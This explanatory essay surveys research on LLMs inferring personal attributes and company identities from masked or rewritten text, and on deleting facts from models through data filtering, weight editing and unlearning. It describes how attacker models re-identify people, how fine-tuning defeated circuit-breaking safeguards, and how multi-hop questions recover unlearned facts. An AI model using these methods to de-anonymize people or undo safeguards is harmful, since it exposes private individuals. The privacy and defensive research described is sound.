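One of the group's synthetic examples shows a diffuse inference during this process. In a comment dated 2014, a 45-year-old makes fun of her high school years, describing her teased bangs, neon windbreakers and shoulder pads. She compares herself to Madonna, explicitly mentions the late 80s, and teases someone younger about the Spice Girls. GPT-4 first guessed that she was 43. The first rewrite removed the decade and Madonna, and the guess dropped to 38. The second removed the Spice Girls, and the guess rose to 42, because the windbreakers and shoulder pads still suggested the 1980s. The guess fell to 28 only after the third rewrite replaced the clothes with "certain fashion choices".

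In the same comment, Azure masked the decade and the names Madonna and the Spice Girls but left the mention of clothes, and GPT-4 guessed 41. Its explanation quoted the phrase about Madonna as if the name were still there. The rest of the sentence, and perhaps the seven asterisks, one for each letter, had been enough for it to fill in the name. A model can recover a masked word this way whenever the surrounding words strongly suggest it.

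Some correct guesses don't rely on anything specific to the writer. Staab and colleagues describe texts about topics such as shades of lipstick, where the attacker correctly guessed that the writer was a woman even after the rewriter had removed every mention of the writer's sex. The researchers leave open whether such a text counts as anonymized. The model would presumably make the same guess about a man who wrote the same words, because the guess rests only on the fact that most people who write about wearing lipstick are women. That may be enough for an advertiser, who can accept some errors. The topic is a cue with a likelihood ratio well above 1, and the writer can't remove it and still post about lipstick.

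To see how often this happened, the researchers had the attacker model label each guess as based on direct evidence in the text or only on statistical bias. The share of correct guesses labeled as based on direct evidence was lower for the rewritten texts than for the masked ones. This suggests that rewriting removed some of the evidence about the particular person, and that the accuracy figures understate the effect of rewriting. The support is weak, though, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

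### Testing the same kinds of facts in different wording

Krčo and colleagues come closest to a later replication of the comparison by explicitness. In RAT-Bench, they controlled how openly a text reveals a fact instead of grading it afterwards. They drew 100 records from US census data, each for a person whose combination of five indirect identifiers was nearly unique in the population. They added one invented direct identifier to each record, such as a phone number or an address. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote a conversation around each record, set in a medical appointment, a chat with an AI assistant or a meeting.

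The facts appear in the conversations in one of three ways. With standard wording, the person says "I am divorced" or gives a phone number in the usual format. With non-standard wording, the fact is still explicit but is written or said in an unusual way, as when someone says "euhm" in the middle of a phone number or writes "cali" for California. In the implicit versions, the person only hints at the facts, for example by mentioning a Bay Area train. These versions contain no direct identifiers, because people don't realistically hint at a phone number.

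Twelve tools then anonymized the texts, and GPT-4.1 tried to recover the identifiers. The table gives the share of people the model re-identified under the scoring rule from the first section. The last four rows are for the rewriting loop of Staab and colleagues, which Krčo and colleagues ran with four lists of attributes to protect.

| Treatment | Standard wording | Non-standard wording | Implicit |
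| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of the twelve tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a general redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Loop, exact list of 15 attributes | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Loop, the same list plus ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Loop, five of the 15 attributes | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Loop, generic list from another tool | 56% | 84% | 26% |

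The tools reduced the risk much less for implicit facts than for standard wording, even though the final rate was lower (28% versus 44%). GPT-4.1 could re-identify only 32% of the people from the untouched implicit texts, so the average tool lowered the risk by four points, compared with 56 points for standard wording. Masking also helped most with plain statements in the Reddit data, although the two results came from different groups using different models and measures of success.

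Krčo and colleagues also ran four of the tools on texts with only one direct identifier, in standard wording, and no indirect ones. GPT-4.1 missed the identifier in 1% of cases, and the worst tool, which replaces words with similar ones at random, missed it in 33%. This is the simplest version of Claire's case. The rest of a conversation contains no evidence about a randomly generated phone number, so once the number is gone, an attacker can only guess.

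More identifiers give a tool more chances to miss one, and a single miss is enough to count as re-identification under the scoring rule. With five direct identifiers in the text, the worst tool let the attacker re-identify 94% of the people. If each identifier had an independent 33% chance of being missed, the figure would be about 86%, so most of the increase comes from having more identifiers to catch.

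The benchmark is limited as evidence about real writing. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations under instructions to include particular facts, so they may contain fewer accidental cues than years of someone's comments. It was also the attacker and one of the anonymizers. The researchers tried newer models as attackers, but GPT-5, for instance, often refused to guess. The results therefore do not show what a stronger model that did guess would recover.

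### A missed cue and a sufficient remainder

An inference can survive anonymization because the tool left the cue in the text, or because it removed the cue and the remaining cues were enough. Both count as failures of the tool, and studies usually report them in a single number. Only the second case supports the aggregation thesis, because the first doesn't test what happens when the cue is removed.

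Many of the missed cues that Krčo and colleagues print are mundane. One tool masked the name John Barker where he introduced himself but not where the chatbot repeated it. Another masked a social security number in a chatbot's summary but not in the sentence where the person had first given it. Azure missed a first name that someone spelled out letter by letter. A tool called Scrubadub labeled a passage about eye strain as an email address and left the real address, written with "at" and "dot", unmasked.

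In other examples, removing one cue was not enough. A tool masked "husband" in a widow's remark but left the words saying that he had passed away two winters ago and that she now lived alone, so the attacker easily inferred her marital status. In a synthetic comment by Staab and colleagues about seafood in Auckland, Azure masked a Māori word for seafood, but GPT-4 inferred New Zealand from the green-lipped mussels instead.

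For individual attributes, RAT-Bench counts an attribute as removed only if the attacker can no longer recover it. By that measure, the tools rarely removed more than a fifth of the indirect identifiers, except for dates of birth and, with some tools, states and races. The measure cannot distinguish between cases where the tools left the cues in and cases where the attacker relied on other cues.

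The experiments that kept the loop's models the same and changed only the list of attributes to protect are more informative. With the exact list, the attacker re-identified 2% of the people in the standard-wording texts, and with a random third of that list it re-identified 44%. In a simpler test on 50 of the texts, GPT-4.1 left 30% of people identifiable with a general redaction prompt and 14% when the prompt named all 15 attributes. Most of the failures with standard wording therefore seem to be cases where the tool was not looking for the cue. If the remaining text had been enough to reveal those facts, naming the attributes would have helped much less.

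The 2% result shows that an editor who knows which facts to protect can find nearly all the evidence for them in texts like these. It does not prove that each stated fact had a single dominant cue, because the loop can also remove supporting cues. The 18% that remains for non-standard wording is harder to interpret, since the loop may have missed an unusual phrase or removed too little of its context.

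Comparisons across languages distinguish the failures better. Krčo and colleagues generated 50 texts in Spanish and 50 in Simplified Chinese about people from the English benchmark, again in standard wording. After masking with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, 48% of people were re-identified in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. With GPT-4.1 as the anonymizer, the share stayed between 24% and 26% in all three languages. The texts contained the same kinds of facts in each language, so Presidio most likely did worse in Spanish and Chinese because it recognizes fewer of the cues outside English, as Krčo and colleagues also think.

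This distinction matters for the 82 stated facts that GPT-4 still guessed from the masked Reddit comments. Azure does leave some plain statements readable. In one RAT-Bench text, a person says they are a "gaming services worker", and Azure masked "worker" but left "gaming services". If many of the 82 were like that, a better masking tool would have brought grade 1 accuracy closer to the base rate. If Azure had removed the statements and GPT-4 used other cues, better masking of the statements would have changed little. Staab and colleagues do not say how many of the 82 were of each kind. Anyone with the masked comments could find out by checking whether each statement was still legible, but the researchers have kept the dataset private to protect the people in it.

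## A name or phrase that calls up a memorized fact

Anyone who reads "I live in Lyon" knows where Claire lives. Other phrases reveal a fact only to a reader who already knows something about the world. Staab and colleagues open their 2023 study with a comment whose writer complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work, and about always getting stuck there "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, because drivers use this maneuver particularly in that city. (In a hook turn, a driver turns right from the far left of the road, which keeps the tram tracks in the middle clear.)

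This inference needs both a trigger and a memorized association. The trigger is a name or phrase in the input that calls up a fact, here "hook turn". The memorized association is the link between hook turns and Melbourne, which GPT-4 learned in training and recalls rather than works out. An editor can break the inference by deleting the phrase, and a developer can try to break it by deleting the association from the model's weights.

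How much evidence a phrase provides depends on what the model associates with it. Suppose that 1 in 100 posters on a forum lives in Melbourne, and that people there are 1,000 times as likely as others to mention a hook turn on their commute. The phrase raises the probability of Melbourne from 1% to 91% for a model that has learned this association, but leaves it at 1% for a model that has never come across the term.

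There is some evidence of this structure inside models. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) looked for single neurons, the small computing units of a network, that give access to what a model knows about a person or thing. For many of the entities tested, activating one neuron made the model give answers that fit that entity. The effect held when the name appeared as an alias, an acronym, a misspelling or a form from another language. Not every entity had such a neuron, and popular entities had one more often. If models generally work this way, replacing "Microsoft" with "MSFT" or "Micorsoft" does not remove the cue, because all three lead to the same stored knowledge.

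### What deletion would leave

The inference from the hook-turn comment is less subtle than it looks, because only the phrase "hook turn" points to Melbourne. Without it, the comment describes a commuter waiting a long time at an unpleasant intersection, which happens in every large city. "Intersection" is a little more common in American and Australian English than in British English, but that isn't enough to identify a city. A model would presumably guess somewhere populous and usually be wrong.

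Replacing the mention of a hook turn with "waiting to turn right" would leave some evidence of location, because a right turn is usually the slower one only where traffic keeps left. "Waiting to turn" removes that clue. A tool that looks for names of places and people will probably miss "hook turn", so an editor has to know what the phrase reveals or ask a model.

The comment about the "left shark thing" needs two details to place its writer near the stadium in Glendale, Arizona, in early 2015: the shark, and the writer's walk over to see it live after final exams. More than 100 million people watched that Super Bowl halftime show on television, so without the walk, a joke about the shark is almost no evidence of where someone lives. Without the shark, the comment shows only that a student walked to some live event after exams. Deleting either detail should therefore be enough, although a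 date stamp could undo the deletion of the shark, since a model may recall the Super Bowl from its date.

Each inference fails without one phrase, which fits the large drop in accuracy that masking caused for look-up cases in the Reddit data.

### Company names and remembered outcomes

Researchers have tested this kind of removal most thoroughly on company names. To find out whether a model can predict share prices from news, an investor usually tests it on old news and checks what the prices did next. If the model's training data include later material, its prediction may come from a memorized outcome instead of the news, an error that economists call look-ahead bias. In that case, the company's name triggers recall of the outcome.

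In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much models remember by asking GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on every trading day from 1990 to early 2025. Its answers were off by an average of 0.61% for days before its training data ended in October 2023 and 16.87% for later days. Its recall of individual companies' share prices was uneven. Its average error was 0.37% for Meta's month-end prices but 36% for Apple, whose price history is much longer.

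Telling the model to ignore memorized facts did not help. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in a given quarter and told it to use nothing later than 2010. It was right for 98.0% of the quarters after 2010, slightly more than for earlier quarters. For the handful of quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time.

Masking is meant to remove the name or phrase that triggers recall. Glasserman and Lin (2023) ran an early test of it in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, using GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They collected about 311,000 headlines, asked the model whether each was good or bad news for the company's share price, and simulated buying after good news and selling after bad. They then repeated the exercise with the company's name replaced by "Blahblahblah".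 Because a headline about a new iPhone points to Apple even without the name, they also replaced up to 20 products and services per company, which they looked up in a Google database.

On headlines from the model's training period, trading on the masked versions earned more than trading on the originals. Remembering the outcome can only help, so Glasserman and Lin concluded that the names must do harm in another way, which they call distraction. General knowledge about a company interferes with how the model reads a particular headline. For example, a model that knows Google did well in 2019 may call it good news that Google will announce its results tomorrow, although the headline is neutral. The effect was strongest for large companies. On headlines from after the training period, the difference was no longer statistically significant, apart from borderline evidence for larger companies.

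We can't tell from the higher trading returns whether GPT-3.5 still recognized the companies, and some of the printed examples suggest that it could have. In one masked headline, the game "Halo Infinite" will not debut with the new "Blahblahblah". The procedure had removed the names of Microsoft and its Xbox console, but Halo is a Microsoft game. Another headline is about merger talks between the chip makers AMD and Xilinx. The procedure masked only the company in question, so the version that hides AMD still names Xilinx, and vice versa.

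### Masking until a model fails to recognize the company

Engelberg and colleagues developed entity neutering, in which a model masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text until a separate model can no longer name the company. The abstract of a talk by William Mullins at the Universidad de Chile gives results for more than 500,000 financial news articles. After neutering, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. When they failed to identify it, the sentiment extracted from the neutered article matched that of the original more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about as well.

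Masking with paraphrase hides companies much better than simple masking does. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, compared the two on earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. The companies came from the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. GPT-4o-mini still named the company in 66.9% of the calls after a standard entity tool replaced names, dates and numbers with placeholders, but in 9.0% after masking with paraphrase. GPT-4o-mini also did the masking and paraphrasing, so a stronger model might identify more of the companies.

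Lopez-Lira and colleagues found much higher rates with a larger model and more famous companies. They applied the neutering approach to chief executives' opening statements and asked GPT-4o for the company, quarter and year. It named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85% of the calls by each of seven large technology companies. For Apple, it also got the quarter and year right 93.2% of the time. These results are consistent with the 9% figure, because people write far more about Apple than about a typical Russell 3000 company, so a model has more associations that a stray detail can call up.

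Less famous companies can be recognizable too. GPT-4o identified a masked call as one by Ethan Allen, a furniture maker, from the first quarter of 2018. Much of the remaining text is generic business language, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe it, but the excerpt they print also mentions "design centers" (Ethan Allen's term for its stores), a retail division alongside a wholesale business, and a large order that the customer asked the company to hold back. The company attributes part of its rise in earnings to a change in the tax laws, which fits early 2018, just after the United States cut its corporate tax rate. "Design centers" may almost be a trigger by itself, while the other details only narrow the possibilities. One example can't show how many of these details GPT-4o needed.

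If a model correctly identifies a masked company, the masking has failed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress that a failure to identify it is weak evidence that the masking worked, because a different prompt might bring out the name and the model may not need the name at all. They describe a 2007 article about housing that a reader at the time would have called optimistic. A model that knows about the 2008 crisis may call it negative, whichever company it concerns. In that case the period is enough to call up the outcome, even when the company is hidden. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) therefore proposes to diagnose the bias in a forecast rather than try to remove it.

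### The same masked text and different models

How well masking works also depends on which model is given the masked text. In the preprint *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) masked news about S&P 500 companies. They removed company names, people's names, stock tickers, dates and price moves, but kept figures such as earnings and revenue because those figures are the news. They gave each model 400 of the masked texts and asked which of four companies, all from the same sector and of similar size, each text was about.

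The three wrong answers were also companies with about as much news coverage as the right one. Without this matching, coverage could give away the answer, because the right company always has at least one news item. When the researchers drew the wrong answers at random, a guesser who looked only at the amount of news scored 36%. With matched candidates, that guesser scored 28%, which the researchers used as their base rate.

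The commercial models picked the right company in 62% to 74% of cases. Laya, a model with openly available weights, did so in 32%, which a sample of 400 can hardly distinguish from 28%. The same texts were nearly anonymous to Laya, but not to the commercial models. (Choosing among four companies is much easier than naming one unprompted, so these rates are not comparable with those for earnings calls.)

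The researchers give a drug approval, a store count and a range of forecast results as examples of details that can point to one company. Each detail can do this only for a model that has the matching association. Laya may lack these associations or may have them and fail to use them, and the test doesn't show which. Either way, someone who checked the masked texts with Laya alone would have concluded that they were safe.

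A model can recognize a company without remembering how its shares moved. When the researchers put the names back, the commercial model that was best at recognizing companies did not predict share prices noticeably better. The correlation between its readings and the day's moves was 0.029 with names and 0.026 without. Dehkordi and colleagues say that this is not a direct test of memory. They have registered a plan for one, using news published after the models' release, but have not yet run it. So far, their study shows that masking failed to hide the companies, but not that this distorted the forecasts.

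Two of the study's authors work for Zanista AI, which develops the commercial news feed used in the study, and another works for TailState Intelligence, which prepared the data. An AI assistant, Claude, ran the analysis under the authors' direction and drafted the paper. The data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the recognition test on the same texts. In the study's favor, the researchers decided in advance that a model recognizing more than 40% of the companies would fail their screen, and reported that every commercial model they screened failed.

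### What masking costs

Even when a mask hides the company, the removal can fail, because the name also calls up knowledge that the task needs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The news suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest disciplined management at a profitable technology company. Masking reduces both announcements to the fact that some firm will lay off some number of employees.

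To measure this loss separately from any loss of remembered outcomes, Wu and colleagues used 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, all later than the end of GPT-4o-mini's training data. The model read each call and estimated the probability that S&P, the rating agency, would downgrade the company's credit within twelve months. A rise of one standard deviation in the estimate went with a higher chance of an actual downgrade, by 6.1 points for the raw transcript, 4.7 points after simple masking, and 4.9 points after masking with paraphrase. When a regression included both the raw estimate and a masked one, the masked estimate added nothing detectable.

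The two methods lost about the same amount of signal, although the paraphrasing method left fewer than a tenth of the companies recognizable and the other left two thirds. Someone who has already decided to mask can therefore get much more anonymity by paraphrasing, with no visible extra loss of signal, at least for this task.

Wu and colleagues found a similar loss with two other models and in several other tasks, including predicting share returns from headlines. This seems to conflict with Glasserman and Lin, who got better results from masked headlines than from the originals. But Glasserman and Lin used an older model, and their clearest result came from the period covered by its training data. A company's name may interfere less with newer models' predictions, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

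### Comparing forecasts before and after the cutoff

Wu and colleagues also tested whether memory improved the raw estimates. If GPT-4o-mini remembered downgrades, its estimates should predict them better for calls before its training cutoff than for calls after it. The researchers added calls from November 2022 to October 2023 and kept only companies with calls in both periods.

The estimates did not predict better before the cutoff. The 6.1-point association for raw transcripts was about half a point weaker in that period, a difference well within chance, and the masked versions showed the same pattern. But the twelve months after a mid-2023 call run well past the cutoff, so the model could not have remembered many of the relevant downgrades. The researchers repeated the test with a three-month window and again found no sign of memory.

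This is weak evidence that memory played no part. The margin of error, calculated from the published statistics, allows the association to have been two or three points stronger before the cutoff, which would be large compared with 6.1. The test also assumes that downgrades were equally predictable from calls in both periods. The raw transcripts' advantage after the cutoff is better evidence, since remembered downgrades can't explain it.

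That advantage changes how to interpret a gap between raw and masked results. Engelberg and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. But Wu and colleagues found a gap where look-ahead bias should be absent, so some or all of the gap may come from information lost in masking. The gap may not even be an upper bound, because distraction lowers the raw results and narrows it. In Glasserman and Lin's training-period data, the masked headlines did better than the raw ones, so the gap was negative and couldn't be an upper bound on look-ahead bias, which can't be below zero.

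### Where the lost signal was

Wu and colleagues used the simple masking tool again but left one category of detail readable at a time, to find out which masked details mattered. The table gives the increase in the chance of a downgrade associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the model's estimate.

| Details left readable | Increase in points |
| --- | --- |
| All (raw transcript) | 6.1 |
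| Numbers, including dates | 5.8 |
| Names of people and organizations | 5.8 |
| Products, laws, events and similar | 5.1 |
| Places | 4.9 |
| None | 4.7 |

Leaving either the numbers or the names of people and organizations unmasked recovered most of the loss. These categories are also much more common in the transcripts than the other two, so the result doesn't show that a single number matters more than a single place name. It does show a conflict in masking more thoroughly, because details such as a store count or a profit forecast can help a model recognize the company but are also among those the model's forecast depends on most.

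Some of the loss occurred even where the relevant passage survived. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each transcript on ten factors from S&P's rating method, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quote the passage that best supported each score. Masking sometimes removed the evidence or led the model to cite a different passage. For competitive position, only about a third of the original quotes survived. At other times the model quoted the same passage but assessed the risk differently, usually more pessimistically.

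To divide the loss between these two effects, the researchers built one hybrid score that changed only the evidence and another that changed only the reading of shared passages, then measured how much each change reduced predictive power. Lost or replaced evidence accounted for about 41% of the decline and changed reading for about 59%, with nearly the same split for both masking methods. The exact shares are uncertain because the passage a model quotes may not be what determined its score. But if the split is roughly right, a tool that preserved every sentence except for its names and numbers would still lose more than half of the predictive power that masking loses now.

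### When the name is enough

A company's name is a dominant cue for its identity when nothing else in the text calls up the same company. The headline about Google's upcoming results comes close to this, since every listed company announces results. Masking the name hides the company and loses little useful information, because the headline is neutral news for any company.

In the headline about the new iPhone, both the company's name and the product call up Apple. Removing only one fails because the other remains, but removing both may work. An editor can often find more triggers by listing a company's products, executives and merger partners. For a famous company the list is long, and a tool can easily miss an entry, as the Halo example shows.

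The Ethan Allen call is harder to edit if GPT-4o needed several details together to identify the company. A wholesale business and a change in the tax laws each fit many companies, so neither identifies Ethan Allen by itself. But if such details together still identify it after "design centers" is removed, the inference is diffuse, and an editor would have to blur much of the call, including details that a forecaster wants to keep.

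The same reasoning applies to people. If Claire is a well-known food writer, the title of her cookbook may call up her city as reliably as her name does, so she would have to remove both to hide the city.

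## Deleting a fact from the model

Claire can keep her name and cookbook title out of her comments, but she can't stop a stranger from typing either one into a chatbot and asking where the author lives. Masking a trigger in one text doesn't remove the memorized association from the model other people use. Someone who controls the model can try to delete the association by leaving documents out of training, editing the weights that store it, or training the finished model to forget it.

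### Three routes

To filter the training data, a developer finds the documents that state the fact, drops them and trains the model on the rest. The model then never learns the association, so nobody has to undo it. Finding the documents is the hard part, because a profile of Claire may give only her pen name or be in Japanese. The developer also has to choose the documents before training, because leaving out another one later means training again from the start.

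Editing changes a single association in a finished model. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who published the best-known editing methods in 2022 and 2023, started from the hypothesis that certain layers of a model store facts roughly as a lookup table does. When the model reads Claire's name, it produces a list of numbers k, the key. A weight matrix W turns the key into a second list, the value Wk, from which later layers arrive at "Lyon". The editor chooses a new value v that leads to some other answer, such as "unknown", and replaces W with

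W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

For Claire's key, the new matrix gives exactly v. For a key at right angles to hers, the added term is zero, so the output doesn't change. For keys that partly overlap with Claire's, perhaps those of other French food writers, the output receives part of the correction. The published methods use a more careful version of this formula to keep such side effects small.

Editing is a form of unlearning in the broad sense, but most unlearning methods train the finished model further. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in small steps to make each training text more probable. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, makes the opposite adjustments to make a sentence such as "Claire lives in Lyon" less probable. Too many of these steps damage unrelated knowledge, so developers often also train on a second set of texts to preserve what the model should keep. Representation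 misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, pushes the model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) toward a random direction for text on the unwanted topic and holds them in place for other text.

### Finding the documents that teach a fact

The number of documents a filter has to catch depends on how well known the fact is. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) matched trivia questions with the training documents that mention the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when the training data contained more of these documents, and the researchers report that the relationship is causal. They estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few matching documents.

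This makes filtering more promising for obscure facts. If 20 documents connect a person with a city and a filter catches 95% of them, one is left, and a model may well fail to learn the fact from it. If 10,000 documents connect them, the same filter leaves 500. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that most knowledge in web-scale training data is rare.

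The largest open test of filtering removed a topic instead of a single fact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two key terms from a list another model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the topic. The strict version dropped every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a final phase with more specialized text. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase and dropped 4.96% of that phase's documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

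When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer to a question on its own, they did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in other subjects. Ordinary multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret, because a model can score far above 25% without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the original test right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore set aside the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the activations for the unwanted topic.

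The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well, so they could still read a passage and draw a conclusion from it. Similarly, a model that wasn't trained on a profile of Claire can't recall Lyon from her name, but it can read the city in her profile if it finds the profile with a search tool.

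Models treated with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. Circuit breaking failed after an attacker trained the models further on biology texts, and no defense the researchers tried worked against further training combined with a supplied abstract.

Filtering seems to work less well on habits than on facts. Two other groups filtered toxic and harmful text out of training, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues, who note these results, suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering suits facts, just as deleting "Lyon" suits Claire's comments, because a small part of the data contains most of the relevant information.

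### Dropping the weights that few texts use

A developer may not know which facts a trained model has memorized. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorized material in the model's weights. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. Shifting the weights a small distance s from a point where the loss is lowest raises the loss by about ½cs², where c is the curvature in the direction of the shift. The same small shift can therefore have little effect in a direction of low curvature but spoil the prediction in a direction of high curvature.

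A memorized passage has high curvature in some directions, because the model can recite it only if certain weights are almost exactly right. Different memorized passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for one text out of 1,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 2 for all 1,000. Their average curvatures are 0.05 and 2. Sorting by average curvature therefore puts the directions that many texts share at the top and those that few texts use at the bottom.

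Measuring the curvature in every direction is infeasible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an established approximation. They ran about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and recorded, for each weight matrix they wanted to edit, the main patterns in its inputs and the output patterns to which the loss was most sensitive. Each pairing of an input pattern with an output pattern is one component of the matrix, and its score, the product of the two patterns' strengths, estimates its curvature. If the input patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and the output patterns have strengths 4 and 1, the four components score 12, 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 20. The edit keeps the highest-scoring components until they make up a chosen share of the total and sets the rest to zero. The researchers chose a share of 60% for their language model, which in this example would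 keep only the component with a score of 12.

Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data are public. The model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On famous historical quotations, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, which learns from a list of passages to forget, reduced recitation to 6.0% on the training passages, but the model could still recite 60.0% of the quotations. Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages only to decide which layers to edit.

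The edited model kept very different shares of its original scores on different kinds of tasks.

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

These results are evidence that an inference can be suppressed without damaging the general skill behind it. The edited model recited almost nothing but could still reason and answer questions about a text it was given. If an unwanted inference depends on recall, a developer can in principle weaken the recall without weakening the reasoning. An inference from Marion's hints would be harder to stop this way, because the hints are in the input. Weakening recall would hinder it only where interpreting a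 hint requires a rare fact, such as which city has that tram line.

The edit is a poor tool for deleting a particular fact, though, because most closed-book knowledge survived it and the developer can't choose which facts it deletes. Accuracy barely changed on common facts, such as the largest city of a country, but fell by 78% relative to the unedited model on the chief executives of companies. This may make the edit useful for privacy, since where a private person lives is usually a rare fact, but it would also delete many rare facts that people want the model to know.

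The arithmetic loss is a more serious problem for the idea that facts and skills are separate. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found that three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized its sums, in which case the edit removed memories as intended. Or exact calculation may be a real skill that relies on precise, narrowly used directions in the weights. They can't tell which. If it is a skill, low average curvature identifies whatever is rarely used, memorized or not, and an edit that removes memorized facts will also damage some skills. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

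### Facts that follow from other facts

An edit that deletes exactly one fact from a model may leave other facts that imply it. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that Anna is Ben's mother, but the model still stores that Ben is Anna's son and that Anna is a woman. If Ben is Anna's son, Anna is his parent, and a female parent is a mother. Anyone who can get the two remaining facts out of the model can work out the deleted one.

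To block this derivation, the developer has to delete one of the two supporting facts as well. If the developer deletes Anna's sex, the model can still infer that she is Ben's parent, and her first name suggests that she is his mother. Deleting "Ben is Anna's son" is better, because Anna's sex alone provides no information about Ben. But if the model also knows that Clara is Ben's full sister and that Anna is Clara's mother, there is a second derivation, which the developer also has to block. In the terms used earlier for cues, the facts within one derivation are synergistic, and separate derivations are redundant with each other.

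*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a definition. An unlearning method removes a set of facts from what the model knows. It has deeply unlearned a target fact if the target is neither among the remaining facts nor deducible from them by repeatedly applying a set of rules, such as the one about female parents. If the target is removed but can still be deduced, the unlearning is superficial. A set of removed facts is minimal if putting back any part of it would allow the deduction again. For Anna and Ben, with only the original two supporting facts, there are two minimal sets, each consisting of the target and one supporting fact.

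To test existing methods, the researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules about families. They trained four models on these facts, then used four methods to try to make the models unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time. They scored each attempt on recall and accuracy. For recall, they calculated the share of each minimal set that the method had removed and took the largest. Accuracy was the share of the other facts that the model still knew.

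No method reached 80% on both scores. The best result came from gradient ascent on Meta's Llama 2 7B, where deleting one fact with 80% recall left 77% of the other facts. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so the difficulty lies in removing the supporting facts. For some targets, a developer would have to remove more than ten of these.

A recall of 80% is also a generous threshold. Deduction becomes impossible only when the method has removed some minimal set completely, so at 80% the target still follows from the facts left in the model. The test is harsh in other respects, because families are unusually rich in facts that imply each other and the rules treat every implication as certain. Under one rule, a woman's husband's child is also her child, which is wrong for stepchildren. By contrast, no rule derives someone's phone number from other facts about them.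 Deleting a fact like that is enough, provided that the deletion reaches every form in which the model stored it.

Editing a fact can also leave related facts unchanged. If someone changes the model's record of who Ben's mother is, its record of his maternal grandmother should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, found that prominent editing methods often fail to make such further changes. When they fail, correcting a fact leaves the model contradicting itself, and deleting one leaves related facts that can help someone reconstruct it.

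More recent work extends the test beyond fixed rules. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a procedure that asks the unlearned model for facts related to the target, accounts for its uncertainty about some of them, and has a second, stronger model try to infer the target from those facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) traces a target fact backward to find which supporting facts a developer has to remove.

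Users can exploit such connections through ordinary questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares direct questions with multi-hop ones, which reach the fact through an intermediate step, such as "Who is the mother of Clara's brother?" Unlearned facts were often easier to recover through multi-hop questions. A developer who tests only the direct question will tend to overestimate how much the unlearning removed.

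### Facts rebuilt from scattered hints

Filtering is open to a similar objection, because a developer may remove every document that states a fact and still leave thousands that each hint at it faintly. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints during training. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 further on statements giving each labeled city's distance and direction from known cities.

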